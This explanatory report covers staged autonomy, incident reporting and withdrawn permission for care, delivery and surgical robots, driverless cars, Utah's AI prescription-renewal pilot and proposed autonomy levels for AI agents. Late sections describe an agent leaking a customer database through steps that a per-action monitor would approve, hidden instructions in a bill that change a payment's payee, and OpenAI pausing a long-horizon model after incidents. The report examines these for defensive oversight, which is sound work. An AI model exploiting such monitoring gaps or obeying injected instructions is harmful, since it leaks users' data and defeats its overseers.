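Japan has subsidised care robots for more than a decade, so its nursing homes have some of the longest experience with them. In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2024), Yong Suk Lee, Toshiaki Iizuka and Karen Eggleston followed homes over several years. Homes that adopted robots tended to employ more people and keep them longer. These homes also used fewer physical restraints and had fewer pressure ulcers among residents.

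The study is independent and much larger than the Moxi trials, but it does not prove that robots caused the improvements, because well-run homes may be more likely both to buy robots and to care well for their residents. The strongest link with staffing was for monitoring robots, which typically use sensors to alert staff when a resident gets up or needs help. Many of these devices never move, and staff still provide the help themselves. Their success is a good reason to buy sensors, but it is little evidence of whether a robot could safely lift somebody.

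The anthropologist James Wright was more pessimistic in *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023). He did fieldwork at a care home that tried three robots, and found that they often added to the work they were supposed to reduce. Care workers soon gave up on Hug, a machine for lifting residents, because moving it from room to room took too long. Pepper, a small humanoid, led exercise sessions, but a worker had to stand beside it and copy its movements to get residents to join in. Paro, a robotic seal, also needed staff attention.

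The two studies are compatible, because a sensor that saves a night worker unnecessary visits is a different product from a lifting machine. In Wright's account, the home never came close to removing supervision, because the robots worked only with somebody's help and the staff stopped using the lift before the question of leaving it alone with a resident came up.

### Cleaning and disinfection

A disinfection machine has been tested in a much better trial than any of the delivery robots described here. Deverick Anderson and colleagues (2017) compared four ways of cleaning rooms at nine American hospitals, each of which used all four in a random order. Adding ultraviolet light to standard cleaning reduced the rate at which the next patients picked up certain resistant bacteria by about 30 per cent. It did not help against *Clostridioides difficile*, a cause of severe diarrhoea, when staff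 had cleaned with bleach. A later randomised trial at Johns Hopkins, on wards for cancer and transplant patients, found no clear benefit from ultraviolet light.

Sellers often call these disinfecting lamps robots, but in the nine-hospital trial staff wheeled the lamp into an empty room, shut the door and started it, so the trial did not test autonomy. A version that drives itself from room to room would have to check that nobody is inside before it switches on, because the light can injure eyes and skin. A hospital could rely on the trial to judge whether the light kills bacteria well enough to protect patients, but it would need new evidence that the robot can tell an occupied room from an empty one.

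Floor-cleaning robots in shops have less autonomy. A worker drives one common type around the shop once, and it then repeats the route, stopping for obstacles or steering around them. In 2022, the American retailer Sam's Club added cameras to its scrubbers in almost 600 stores so that they could check shelf stock as they cleaned. This was a cautious expansion because the robots only had to look at the shelves along their existing routes, whereas adding an arm to restock them would have created new ways to hurt customers.

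### Restaurants, shops and pavements

Restaurant robots mostly carry dishes from the kitchen to a table, where customers or staff lift them off. The Japanese chain Skylark had installed about 3,000 of them in roughly 2,100 restaurants by the end of 2022. The American chain Chili's tried a similar robot for much the same work in about 60 restaurants, but stopped expanding the trial that year.

A company may also stop using a robot that works as intended. Walmart used robots to scan shelves in about 500 stores but ended the contract in 2020, reportedly because it had found simpler methods that worked about as well. A regulator could not use that decision to judge whether the robots were safe.

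Nobody seems to count injuries from hospital and service robots as systematically as the American government counts driverless car crashes. Employers in the United States have to record many injuries to workers, but this requirement doesn't cover customers, such as one scalded by soup from a robot's tray. The public mostly hears about individual cases. In 2016, a security robot at a shopping centre in Palo Alto, California, knocked over a toddler and ran over his foot. In 2019, a wheelchair user in Pittsburgh reported that a Starship delivery robot had blocked the kerb ramp while she was still in the road, and the University of Pittsburgh paused its trial. In 2024, a Starship robot knocked down an employee of Arizona State University.

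Starship claimed more than 9 million deliveries by late 2025, so the few known incidents could mean that the injury rate is very low, or that journalists never heard about other incidents. The Pittsburgh case left somebody stuck in traffic but would not have counted as a collision. A permit that requires an incident log, as San Mateo County's does, should therefore require the log to include blocked ramps and near misses as well as injuries.

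### Ten thousand reports about surgical robots

Surgical robots have the most detailed public record of failures, because American manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, while doctors and patients may report voluntarily. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues, 2016) analysed 10,624 reports from 2000 to 2013.

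| What was reported | Number or share |
|---|---|
| Deaths | 144 |
| Injuries | 1,391 |
| Malfunctions | 8,061 |
| Burnt or broken pieces of an instrument fell into the patient | 14.7% |
| Electrical arcing from an instrument | 10.5% |
| An instrument moved or acted unexpectedly | 8.6% |
| System errors | 5% |
| Problems with the video image | 2.6% |

In 7.3 per cent of the reports, the surgeon had to switch to operating without the robot. From 2007, reports of injury or death averaged about 83 per 100,000 operations and did not clearly rise or fall, although many more surgeons were using robots.

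This is not the rate at which robots hurt people, because surgery is dangerous even without a robot and a report of a death does not show that the machine caused it. The database can also contain duplicate or incomplete reports, and many events never reach it. Michol Cooper and colleagues (2015) checked news reports and court records and found eight cases that companies had reported late, inaccurately or not at all. Changes in reporting can also look like changes in safety. Intuitive, which makes the da Vinci robot, revised its rules for reporting malfunctions in 2012, and the number of reports then rose sharply.

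The record is still useful for finding faults. A hospital can learn from it to inspect instruments for damage and to practise switching to conventional surgery. But nearly all of these reports concern robots that a surgeon steers, so they contain a lot of information about broken parts and very little about robots that plan or decide.

### More places, mostly the same job

Several of these robots have spread widely, but it matters what exactly has grown.

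| Robot | Growth in use | Change in task or supervision | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| da Vinci | About 523,000 operations in 2013, about 2.7 million in 2024, by Intuitive's count | New kinds of operation; the surgeon still steers | FDA, hospitals |
| Moxi | Three wards, then more than 25 hospitals | Medicines added; the new version needs less help, by Diligent's account | Diligent, hospitals |
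| Skylark's serving robots | About 3,000 robots | Still carry dishes | The restaurant chain |
| Sam's Club scrubbers | Almost 600 stores | Shelf checks added | The retailer |
| Starship | More than 9 million deliveries | Attendants withdrawn; remote staff remain | Starship, with local permission where required |

Most of this expansion has put robots to work on the same narrow job, or a very similar one, in more places, without giving them more autonomy. A robot that carries linen safely in 25 hospitals is more useful than one that does so in a single hospital, and each new building tests whether the first results were luck. But a long record of deliveries doesn't justify letting the robot help patients out of bed, because the deliveries never tested whether it can support a person's weight.

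Starship's practice comes closest to the invented hospital's ladder. In early public trials, an employee walked beside each robot. The company later withdrew these attendants and relied on remote staff to help robots that got stuck. It could have based this reduction in supervision on the number of times attendants stepped in, but it has not published a full series of those numbers. Outsiders therefore can't tell how good the robots were when the attendants left or whether the remote staff took over the same work.

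Greater autonomy has more often come from introducing a new robot than from expanding what an existing one may do. The American Hospital Association reports that a robot from the Dutch company Vitestro, which draws blood autonomously, had performed 1,500 draws on more than 1,000 patients in clinical studies. Its developer tested it on that task without first having it prove itself on simpler work such as delivering linen. Even if none of the 1,500 draws had caused a serious injury, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such injuries would be about one in 500, so these studies are an early stage. But they are far more relevant than a million medicine deliveries to a hospital deciding whether to let a robot draw blood.

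## Software changes, incidents and withdrawn permission

A company usually gets permission with one version of its software and then operates with later ones. Suppose it drives California's 50,000 qualifying miles without a crash but releases ten versions along the way, each driven for 5,000 miles. By the rule of three, the full record gives an upper bound of 60 crashes per million miles. The latest version is the one that will carry passengers, and its 5,000 miles give an upper bound of 600 crashes per million miles, about 150 times the human rate.

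Some of the older miles may still count. If the last four versions differ only in the screens that passengers see, their 20,000 miles are evidence about the same driving software, and the bound falls to 150. If the driving has changed, the company can run old sensor recordings through the new software and look for moments when the two versions would act differently. The old miles remain good evidence except at those moments, which need simulation or fresh driving because a recording can't show how a cyclist, for example, would have reacted to the new version's choice.

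A fault in Waymo's cars shows how hard it is to tell what a software change will affect. The cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were blocking it, and drove on while its red lights were still flashing. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the fault appeared only with this release. Testing the new prediction method alone might not have revealed it.

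Repeating the 50,000 miles for each release would probably not have caught the fault either. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault over 51 days. If each of the 3,067 affected cars drove 100 miles a day, they received one citation per 1.3 million miles, so a 50,000-mile test would have had about a 4 per cent chance of producing one. The cars probably made the mistake more often than they were cited for it, but putting a school bus in front of a car running each new release would still be a far more efficient test.

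The Insider reports that NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg the agency plans to define "behavioural competencies" for driverless cars and develop federal tests for them. He hopes to finish before the end of President Trump's term. If companies had to repeat the tests after each major update, the results would apply to the software their cars were running.

### Approving changes before they happen

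The FDA lets the maker of a medical device get some future changes approved in advance. The company includes a predetermined change control plan in its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the planned changes without applying again each time. The current guidance for AI is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which covers all three routes to market. The guidance is not binding, so a company may propose another approach.

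The FDA's December 2024 edition divides a plan into three parts. In the example below, a fictional company sells an AI model that marks anatomical landmarks on an ultrasound image before a robot cuts prostate tissue.

| Part of the plan | What the company describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes it intends to make | Retrain the model on images from more hospitals and two more types of scanner |
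| Modification protocol | How it will handle data, retrain the model, test it and install the update | Test on 600 images the model has never processed; at least 95 per cent of landmarks must be within 2 millimetres of the positions urologists chose; start with three hospitals |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of the changes, and how it will reduce the risks | Accuracy may improve for large prostates and worsen for small ones, so report the two separately |

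If a retrained model places only 93 per cent of the landmarks accurately, the company can't release it under the plan. The changes must also keep the device within its intended use, according to *FDA's Predetermined Change Control Plan*, a blog post by the software vendor Greenlight Guru. A version that started cutting before the surgeon approved the landmarks would almost certainly need a new application. The guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change needs a new application, as Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025).

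It isn't always clear which changes are suitable for a plan. FDA Law Blog's *Indeterminate Change*, which discusses a separate draft for medical devices in general, questions why the FDA considered a change involving heart-rhythm alarms unsuitable when the change didn't seem likely to add a new risk.

A fixed minimum accuracy, such as 95 per cent, also prevents gradual decline. If the plan instead let each version be up to one percentage point less accurate than the last, five updates could lower accuracy from 95 to 90 per cent without failing a test. But 600 images are too few to rule out rare dangerous errors. Even if the model made none, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on their rate would be one in 200, so the surgeon would still have to check the marks.

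A similar plan for a driverless car would be harder to write, because an update may change what the car does at any junction, and the right action is often debatable. A regulator could instead approve the company's release process: the tests every version must pass, how many cars get it first, and which events would make the company withdraw it. The tests would miss situations nobody had thought of, but more could be added after each incident.

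Releasing an update to a few cars first limits the harm if the update is bad, but a rare fault can take a long time to appear. If 150 cars get the update first and each drives 100 miles a day, a fault that occurs once per million miles will take about 67 days on average to show up.

### What California checks after approval

Companies don't need California's approval for each software release, so the state relies largely on what they report afterwards. The California DMV deployment rules require crash reports, quarterly figures for mileage and immobilizations, and a copy of any federal defect report on the day the company files it. When the department investigates an incident, it can also demand the software version.

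Freezing the software would be worse, because known faults would stay in cars on the road. California requires companies to certify that they will update their cars when safety or a change in traffic law makes it necessary. But its rule on mileage reports requires each vehicle's miles, not its software version. If companies reported both miles and incidents by version, the department could see whether an update had made the cars worse, without having to approve every one.

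The rules give state and local officials several ways to respond when something goes wrong.

| Measure | What triggers it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of noncompliance, since July 2026 | A police officer sees an apparent traffic violation | The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer asks for priority |
| Emergency exclusion zone | Local emergency officials declare one | Cars inside must leave, and others must stay out |
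| Operational restriction | The DMV finds a problem that doesn't justify full suspension | The company must use fewer cars or a smaller area, avoid some speeds, hours or weather, or put a person back in the car |
| Suspension or revocation | Reasons include unreasonable risk and misleading information | The affected cars stop operating |

The department normally gives 30 days' written notice before it restricts, suspends or revokes a deployment permit. It can act immediately if it finds an imminent hazard, if the company has misrepresented safety information, or if the cars have autonomous functions that the company didn't disclose. The company can ask for a hearing within 21 days, but an immediate order stays in force in the meantime. Covington, a law firm, points out that the rules don't define "unreasonable risk", so a company can't know in advance how many incidents it could have before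 losing its permit.

Regaining permission may take less evidence than expanding it. A taxi company must drive 25,000 test miles to add motorways to its permit. To have a suspension lifted, it must satisfy the department that it has dealt with the problem, with no minimum test distance. Having no minimum makes sense if the problem was a lapsed insurance policy, but after dangerous driving the department should normally require tests of the new software with a safety driver.

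### Cruise in October 2023

The California DMV had restricted Cruise before the crash that led to the company's suspension. In August 2023, a week after the Utilities Commission approved paid driverless rides throughout San Francisco, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, to no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night, and Cruise agreed.

On the evening of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries. Pulling over is usually sensible for a car in trouble, but dangerous if the car doesn't detect that somebody is underneath.

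Cruise met the DMV the next day. The department later said that Cruise had shown it footage only up to the first stop and hadn't disclosed the dragging, which it learned about from another government agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video at that meeting. The department received the full video on 13 October. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported that employees had intended to rely on the video to show regulators what happened, but internet problems disrupted it in some meetings and the employees hadn't explained the dragging themselves. The law firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

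On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless testing and deployment permits with immediate effect, citing danger to the public and Cruise's misrepresentation of safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with safety drivers, which effectively returned it to the first stage. Two days later, Cruise stopped its driverless service in other states too. In November it recalled 950 vehicles to change how their software responded after a crash.

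The financial penalties came later and were small:

- $112,500 to the California Utilities Commission
- $1.5 million to NHTSA, over incomplete crash reports
- a $500,000 criminal fine, under an agreement in which Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation

Losing permission did Cruise far more harm. Its chief executive resigned, the company dismissed about a quarter of its staff, and it never resumed driverless rides for the public. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024. The suspension was not the only reason, since General Motors also cited growing competition and the cost of expanding.

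The DMV depended on Cruise to tell it about the dragging and could not act until it knew. This dependence weakens approval as well as suspension. A company that conceals what happened in a crash could also leave a failed test out of its safety case, and a department that sees only a description of the evidence might not notice.

The current California DMV rules let the department suspend a permit over misleading information and demand video and sensor data after a collision. Every car must carry a recorder that saves at least 30 seconds of data from before a collision, but the rules set no minimum for data from afterwards. In the Cruise case, the most important footage came after the first impact. The department can also depend on the company for police notices, because an officer may leave a notice in the car after a traffic stop, and the company then has to send it in. If cars automatically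 uploaded footage from before and after every serious crash, the department would have evidence that doesn't depend on the company's account.

### The same fault in thousands of cars

Waymo's recalls have covered several thousand cars at a time because the cars share their driving software. In the United States, a recall is a formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy, and a company can often fix the defect without bringing the cars to a garage.

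| Fault | Cars | First known event | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on before a school bus has put away its stop sign | 3,067 | September 2025 | Software fix from 5 November 2025 |
| Slowing but not stopping for floods on faster roads | 3,791 | 20 April 2026 | Limits on where and when the cars could drive, the same day |
| Entering motorway roadworks | 3,871 | 11 April 2026 | Temporary limits on motorway driving later in April |
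| Entering closed motorway lanes | 4,488 | October 2026 | Further limits from 6 November 2026 |
| Moving off against a police officer's signal | 4,488 | May 2026 | Software fix completed on 6 November 2026 |

The second row comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) and the third from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The car counts in the last two rows come from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). For the first three faults, Waymo estimated that every recalled car had the defect.

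In the school bus case, Waymo's engineers found the cause in October 2025, and the company installed a fix in every affected car between 5 and 17 November. It decided to issue a recall on 2 December. By then, Austin's school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while children were travelling to and from school, and the company had refused. This temporary limit would have meant fewer rides for Waymo but protected children while the company tested the fix.

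On 9 November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the fix had worked, because most of the known violations came after Waymo said it had updated every car, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools another six. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The fault had caused no collisions when Waymo filed the recall, but in one Austin incident a car drove on while a student was crossing the street.

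Waymo waited a long time before opening motorway rides to the general public, but faults still appeared. On 11 April 2026, a car drove past a closure sign into motorway roadworks in Phoenix, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved how the cars dealt with closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted motorway driving again the next day.

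Waymo reported the defect on 12 June, according to a letter from NHTSA (2026). On 16 June it started installing software that recognised roadworks better and slowed the cars when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also gave its remote assistants more ways to help, and began resuming motorway driving on 25 June.

Between 1 October and 6 November, another eight cars entered closed motorway lanes, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. Waymo tightened its limits on 6 November, but three more cars drove into roadworks on 9 November. California then barred Waymo from the state's motorways, and the company stopped motorway driving in the rest of the country, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo filed another recall on 19 November, while it was still working on a permanent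 fix. It reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn cases.

Because the cars in a driverless fleet share software, their mistakes are less independent than those of human drivers. If a row of cones confuses one Waymo car, it may confuse every other one that comes along, so a road crew could face several confused cars one after another. Shared software also means that a successful fix reaches the whole fleet within days, faster than a regulator could retrain thousands of human drivers.

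### Does taking permission back work?

Companies and regulators have sometimes restricted permission quickly. Waymo barred its cars from places at risk of flooding on the day of the first known event, and California suspended Cruise 22 days after the crash. But California's motorway ban came seven months after the first known roadworks incident. The state could reasonably have let Waymo try to fix the problem once. When cars entered closed lanes again in October, Waymo's fix had failed, and the state had good reason to impose its own limit immediately.

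None of the recall reports mentions a threshold number of incidents that would automatically have restricted the cars. A simple rule would help. If the same dangerous fault returns after a company says it has fixed it, the company loses permission to operate in the conditions where it occurred until someone outside the company has checked the next fix. Under this rule, Waymo would have lost its motorway permission in October but kept its permission for city streets. But harsh automatic penalties give companies a reason to classify a repeated fault as a new one, or not to report it, so the penalty for hiding an incident has to be much larger than the penalty for having one.

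The motorway ban doesn't show whether California would stop a service that many people depend on. Waymo could still carry passengers on ordinary streets, so most people probably faced slower trips at worst. Cruise was small when California suspended it, and its customers could use ordinary taxis or Waymo. A city with fewer alternatives might hesitate to suspend its main taxi company, especially if the company's driverless cars had a better overall crash record than human drivers. In that case, a full suspension might cause more injuries than it prevented, so it would make more sense to restrict the cars only in the conditions where they are dangerous.

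Growth also makes it harder to restore human supervision. A company can reduce a large fleet's area or speed with a software command, but it needs drivers to bring back supervision. Cruise could return to testing a few cars with safety drivers. Waymo would need about 12,600 people working 40 hours a week to put a driver in each of its 4,488 cars for 16 hours a day, and it couldn't recruit and train them quickly.

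Anyone who approves a wider service should therefore ask how the service would run if the robots had to stop. San Mateo County requires a plan for shutting each robot down by hand, but the hypothetical hospital would also need someone to do the robot's work. If it has dismissed its porters, it may have to choose between using a robot it no longer trusts and delivering medicines late. It could avoid this by keeping enough porters for urgent deliveries and having them take over from the robots for one night every few months.

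## Staged autonomy schemes for AI agents

Since January 2026, patients in Utah have been able to ask an AI system to renew their prescriptions. At first, a doctor checks every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. If the state is satisfied with the results, doctors will check the renewals afterwards, and eventually only a sample of them. The state is removing supervision in steps, much as Beijing moved its safety operators from the front seat to the back. Apart from Utah's pilot and a case at the developer OpenAI, the schemes described below are still proposals.

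### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah law allows a state office to waive certain rules for a limited time to test an AI product. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, sets the terms for the company Doctronic. The state's licensing division agrees not to enforce rules on unlicensed practice against Doctronic's prescription renewals, but harmed patients can still sue. The agreement lasts 12 months, and the state can extend it once by up to another 12.

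The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software compares the prescription with electronic pharmacy records and asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests. If a renewal fits clinical guidelines, the software authorises 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. Otherwise it refers the patient to a doctor. It can't start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

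| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review | What the company measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy | Share of requests approved, agreement with doctors, technical success |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | The same, plus requests by patients and pharmacists for a doctor |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10 per cent of renewals each month | The same, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

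Supervision decreases with each phase, but the list of medicines stays the same. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs once the system has proved safe.

The agreement sets no pass mark for any of these measures. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" in Phase 1 before Phase 2 starts. California's rules for driverless cars also lack a pass mark.

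Under the signed agreement, the 250 refers to patients in total. Drug Topics (2026) instead reports 250 requests, and Medical Economics (2026) reports 250 decisions in each class of drug, which would be a much stronger test. The list started with 192 drugs, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum. It includes vitamin D, but also apixaban, a blood thinner, and flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms. If one patient in 100 takes flecainide, doctors will have checked only two or three flecainide requests before Phase 2.

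A better gate would count renewals of riskier drugs separately. Doctors could stop checking vitamin D renewals in advance after 250 patients but keep checking flecainide renewals until they had seen enough of those too.

### What 91 per cent agreement means

About seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in Phase 1, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Its article reports results from the first five months:

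- The system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases.
- The reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations.
- When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97 per cent of cases.
- Doctors judged 31 per cent of the system's clinical referrals to be overly cautious.

The 97 per cent figure overstates the system's performance. A second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first had doubts, so the second review could raise the system's score but never lower it. A renewal that the first doctor wrongly approved still counted as a success. To correct for this, the state could send a random sample of the approved cases to a second doctor as well.

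Doctors also disagree with one another, so the system could never reach 100 per cent agreement with them. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for its medical board, makes a fairer comparison and reports that doctors agree with the system about as often as they agree with each other. A disagreement over whether a patient needs a blood test first is much less serious than renewing a drug that could stop the patient's heart, so the state also assesses how risky each disagreement was. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page listed no disagreement rated above "minor-to-moderate risk" and no reports of serious safety incidents. The state also acknowledged there that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

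Even if Phase 1 has no dangerous renewals, its 250 patients are too few to rule out a rate of about one in 83, by the rule of three. If Phase 2 also has none, the combined 1,250 patients will lower the highest rate that can't be ruled out to about one in 417. At that rate, a service that renewed 10,000 prescriptions a year would make about 24 dangerous renewals a year.

Phase 3 may not reveal dangerous mistakes quickly. If the system makes ten in a month and doctors review a random 10 per cent of renewals, they have a 65 per cent chance of seeing at least one. With a 5 per cent sample, the chance is 40 per cent. Doctronic must also report any harm it learns about, but it may not learn about a patient who collapses at home and is taken to a hospital where the staff have never heard of the company. Doctors could find more mistakes with the same amount of work by reviewing every blood thinner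 renewal and very few vitamin renewals.

The published results could also go out of date before Phase 2 starts. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can adjust the system to approve more requests, since doctors found many of its referrals too cautious. This might help patients, but the system would then approve requests that the old version would have referred to doctors. The 91 per cent agreement rate doesn't cover these approvals, so doctors should check them in advance if the state is to count them towards Phase 2.

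Doctronic's own doctors did the reviews behind these figures. The state has since started an independent evaluation, which it should finish before it lets the company send renewals without a doctor's prior approval. Fierce Healthcare describes Phase 2, the next stage, as a check of 10 per cent of cases, but the agreement requires doctors to review all of them.

### The medical board wanted to stop it

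The state office and the licensing division decide together whether Doctronic moves up a phase. In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the division, complained that it had learned of the agreement late and called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter.

The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day. It pointed out that a licensed doctor was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. This was a good reason not to suspend Phase 1, but it doesn't address the board's worry about what happens once doctors are less involved. In Phase 2, a doctor has to review each decision "soon after" the system issues it, by which time the patient may have collected the pills. The danger is smaller than with a new prescription because the patient has already been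 taking the drug, but the drug could still harm a patient whose kidneys have failed since the last renewal.

The state can end the agreement at any time, for any reason. It can also change the terms, which has proved more useful so far. In its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to make the pilot conditional on access to patients' existing health records. The State of Utah lists stronger requirements for health records and the removal of one drug among its changes to the pilot. The agreement doesn't specify a result that would send Doctronic back from Phase 2 to Phase 1, so the state would have to decide case by case.

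The state and the board have since set up a joint working group, and the state has asked the board to help evaluate about 40 new pilot proposals. It would have been better to involve the board before the pilot took its first patient, because doctors who hear about a pilot only once it is running can do little but accept it or demand its suspension.

### OpenAI restricted its own model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that, after incidents, the company paused its internal use of a model designed for long tasks. The company later restored limited access while monitoring the model's sequences of actions.

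Monitoring a sequence of actions can reveal harm that no single action shows. Suppose an AI agent opens a customer database to write a report, compresses a file to save space and emails a file to a supplier. Each action may be routine, so a monitor that checks one action at a time could approve all three. But if the file it compressed and emailed was the customer database, the agent has leaked it.

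Doctronic started with the tightest supervision, whereas OpenAI introduced these restrictions only after something had gone wrong. OpenAI alone also decided when to pause, what to fix, how much access to restore and whether the monitoring was good enough. A developer can act faster than an outside regulator because it has the logs and can switch off access within minutes. But its staff lose a useful tool during a pause, so they have a reason to end it early. OpenAI could reduce this conflict of interest by publishing, before it restores access, what would make it pause again, and by letting an outside reviewer see the records.

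### What the proposals would allow

*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* sets out three levels of authority for AI in healthcare. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks agents by the role left to the user. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) proposes a method for organisations that want to use agents. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes four stages for much the same purpose.

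| Proposal | Levels, from least to most autonomy |
|---|---|
| *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* | Flags problems; makes recommendations that humans review; acts directly in a few defined cases |
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | The user is an operator; a collaborator; a consultant; an approver; an observer |
| Cuneo and colleagues | 0: presents information; 1: recommends; 2: acts once a human approves each important action; 3: acts alone within a defined mandate; 4: coordinates broader tasks under supervision |
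| Cheng and colleagues | Assists; plans and works jointly with people; does limited tasks under review; acts within audited limits |

The clinical proposal has the least developed gates. A system reaches the second level after "sufficient confirmation of reliability" and the third after "convincing" evidence of safe and stable behaviour. The description of the levels includes no numbers, no decision-maker, and no rule for moving a system back down.

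The same paper proposes a more practical way to make supervision affordable. A cheap AI model sorts incoming messages and documents, a better one screens them, and the most capable model judges the doubtful cases. Doctors see only the cases it does not dismiss. Suppose the screening model wrongly flags 500 of 10,000 messages a day and correctly flags 20 real problems. If the most capable model dismisses 90 per cent of the false alarms, doctors have to look at 50 false alarms instead of 500. But if it also dismisses 10 per cent of the real problems, two patients a day will need help that no doctor knows about. Doctors should therefore check a sample of the dismissed cases.

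Cuneo and colleagues are much more specific about what a higher level requires. The organisation has to test the complete system, including its tools and safeguards, not just the AI model. Law, contracts and the organisation's own policies have to permit the use, and somebody accountable has to accept the remaining risk. Any expansion requires a new decision, while the organisation can narrow or suspend the agent's work as a protective measure. If the model, tools, data, cost or scale changes, the organisation has to reassess whatever the change affects.

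In one scheme's example, a fictional bank has an assistant that explains bills and prepares payments. The assistant is at level 2 because the client approves each payment. If hidden instructions in a bill change the payee after the client has approved the payment, the payment service must reject the transaction, regardless of the AI model's output. An agent that traded investments within fixed limits could be at level 3, but the bank would have to test and authorise it separately, even if the first assistant had paid many bills correctly.

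Cuneo and colleagues also warn that an absence of incidents is evidence of safety only if the organisation could have detected them. Utah has this problem because harm to patients at home can go undetected. Cuneo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether their method leads to better decisions. The method also leaves the decision to the organisation that expects the agent to save it money.

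*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that a third-party body issue "autonomy certificates", each stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its technical design and environment. Evaluators could choose the level by measuring how little help the agent needs from its user to reach a required standard. Because a certificate applies to one design in one environment, a developer that gave its agent access to a bank account would need a new assessment. However, an agent that needs little help could still be unsafe if, for example, it completed 99 of 100 tasks alone but deleted the user's files on the last one.

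Cheng and colleagues would let an agent advance to the next stage when it has shown reliability, alignment with what people intend, and operational safety. Their framework keeps logs and human escalation at every stage and allows rollback. They illustrate it with a customer service email agent, which they don't present as a real deployment or a test.

### Licensing an AI like a doctor

The State of Utah lists doctor-style licensing as one of four long-term ideas for regulating medical AI. The FDA would evaluate the system's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would then enforce professional standards. Yang and colleagues suggested something similar for surgical robots in 2017. Utah's other three ideas are to keep AI under a doctor's supervision, to rely on clinical trials, or to monitor each system throughout its life.

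Doctronic's three phases look a little like a residency, in which a supervisor first approves each decision and later checks a few. But a medical licence lets a doctor treat almost anything, and the state relies on doctors to recognise what they aren't trained to do. A first licence for an AI system should be much narrower, such as one covering renewals of blood-pressure drugs for adults with recent test results. As with a large robot fleet, the state should also check before granting a licence that enough doctors could take over urgent requests if it had to suspend the system.

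### Are 300 successful experiments enough?

Automated laboratories fall between software agents and robots, because an AI model plans the work and machines pump, heat and mix the chemicals. *Safe-SDL* has six levels for them:

| Level | What the human does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Does the work, with AI as an adviser |
| 1 | Approves each step |
| 2 | Watches continuously while the AI carries out the experiment |
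| 3 | Stands by while the AI works within strict limits |
| 4 | Checks periodically |
| 5 | Nothing; the paper considers this level out of reach at present |

To move from level 2 to level 3, a system needs an incident-free record, "typically hundreds of successful operations". It drops to a lower level automatically after a safety incident or a breach of its limits. It can advance again only after people have found the cause and verified a fix.

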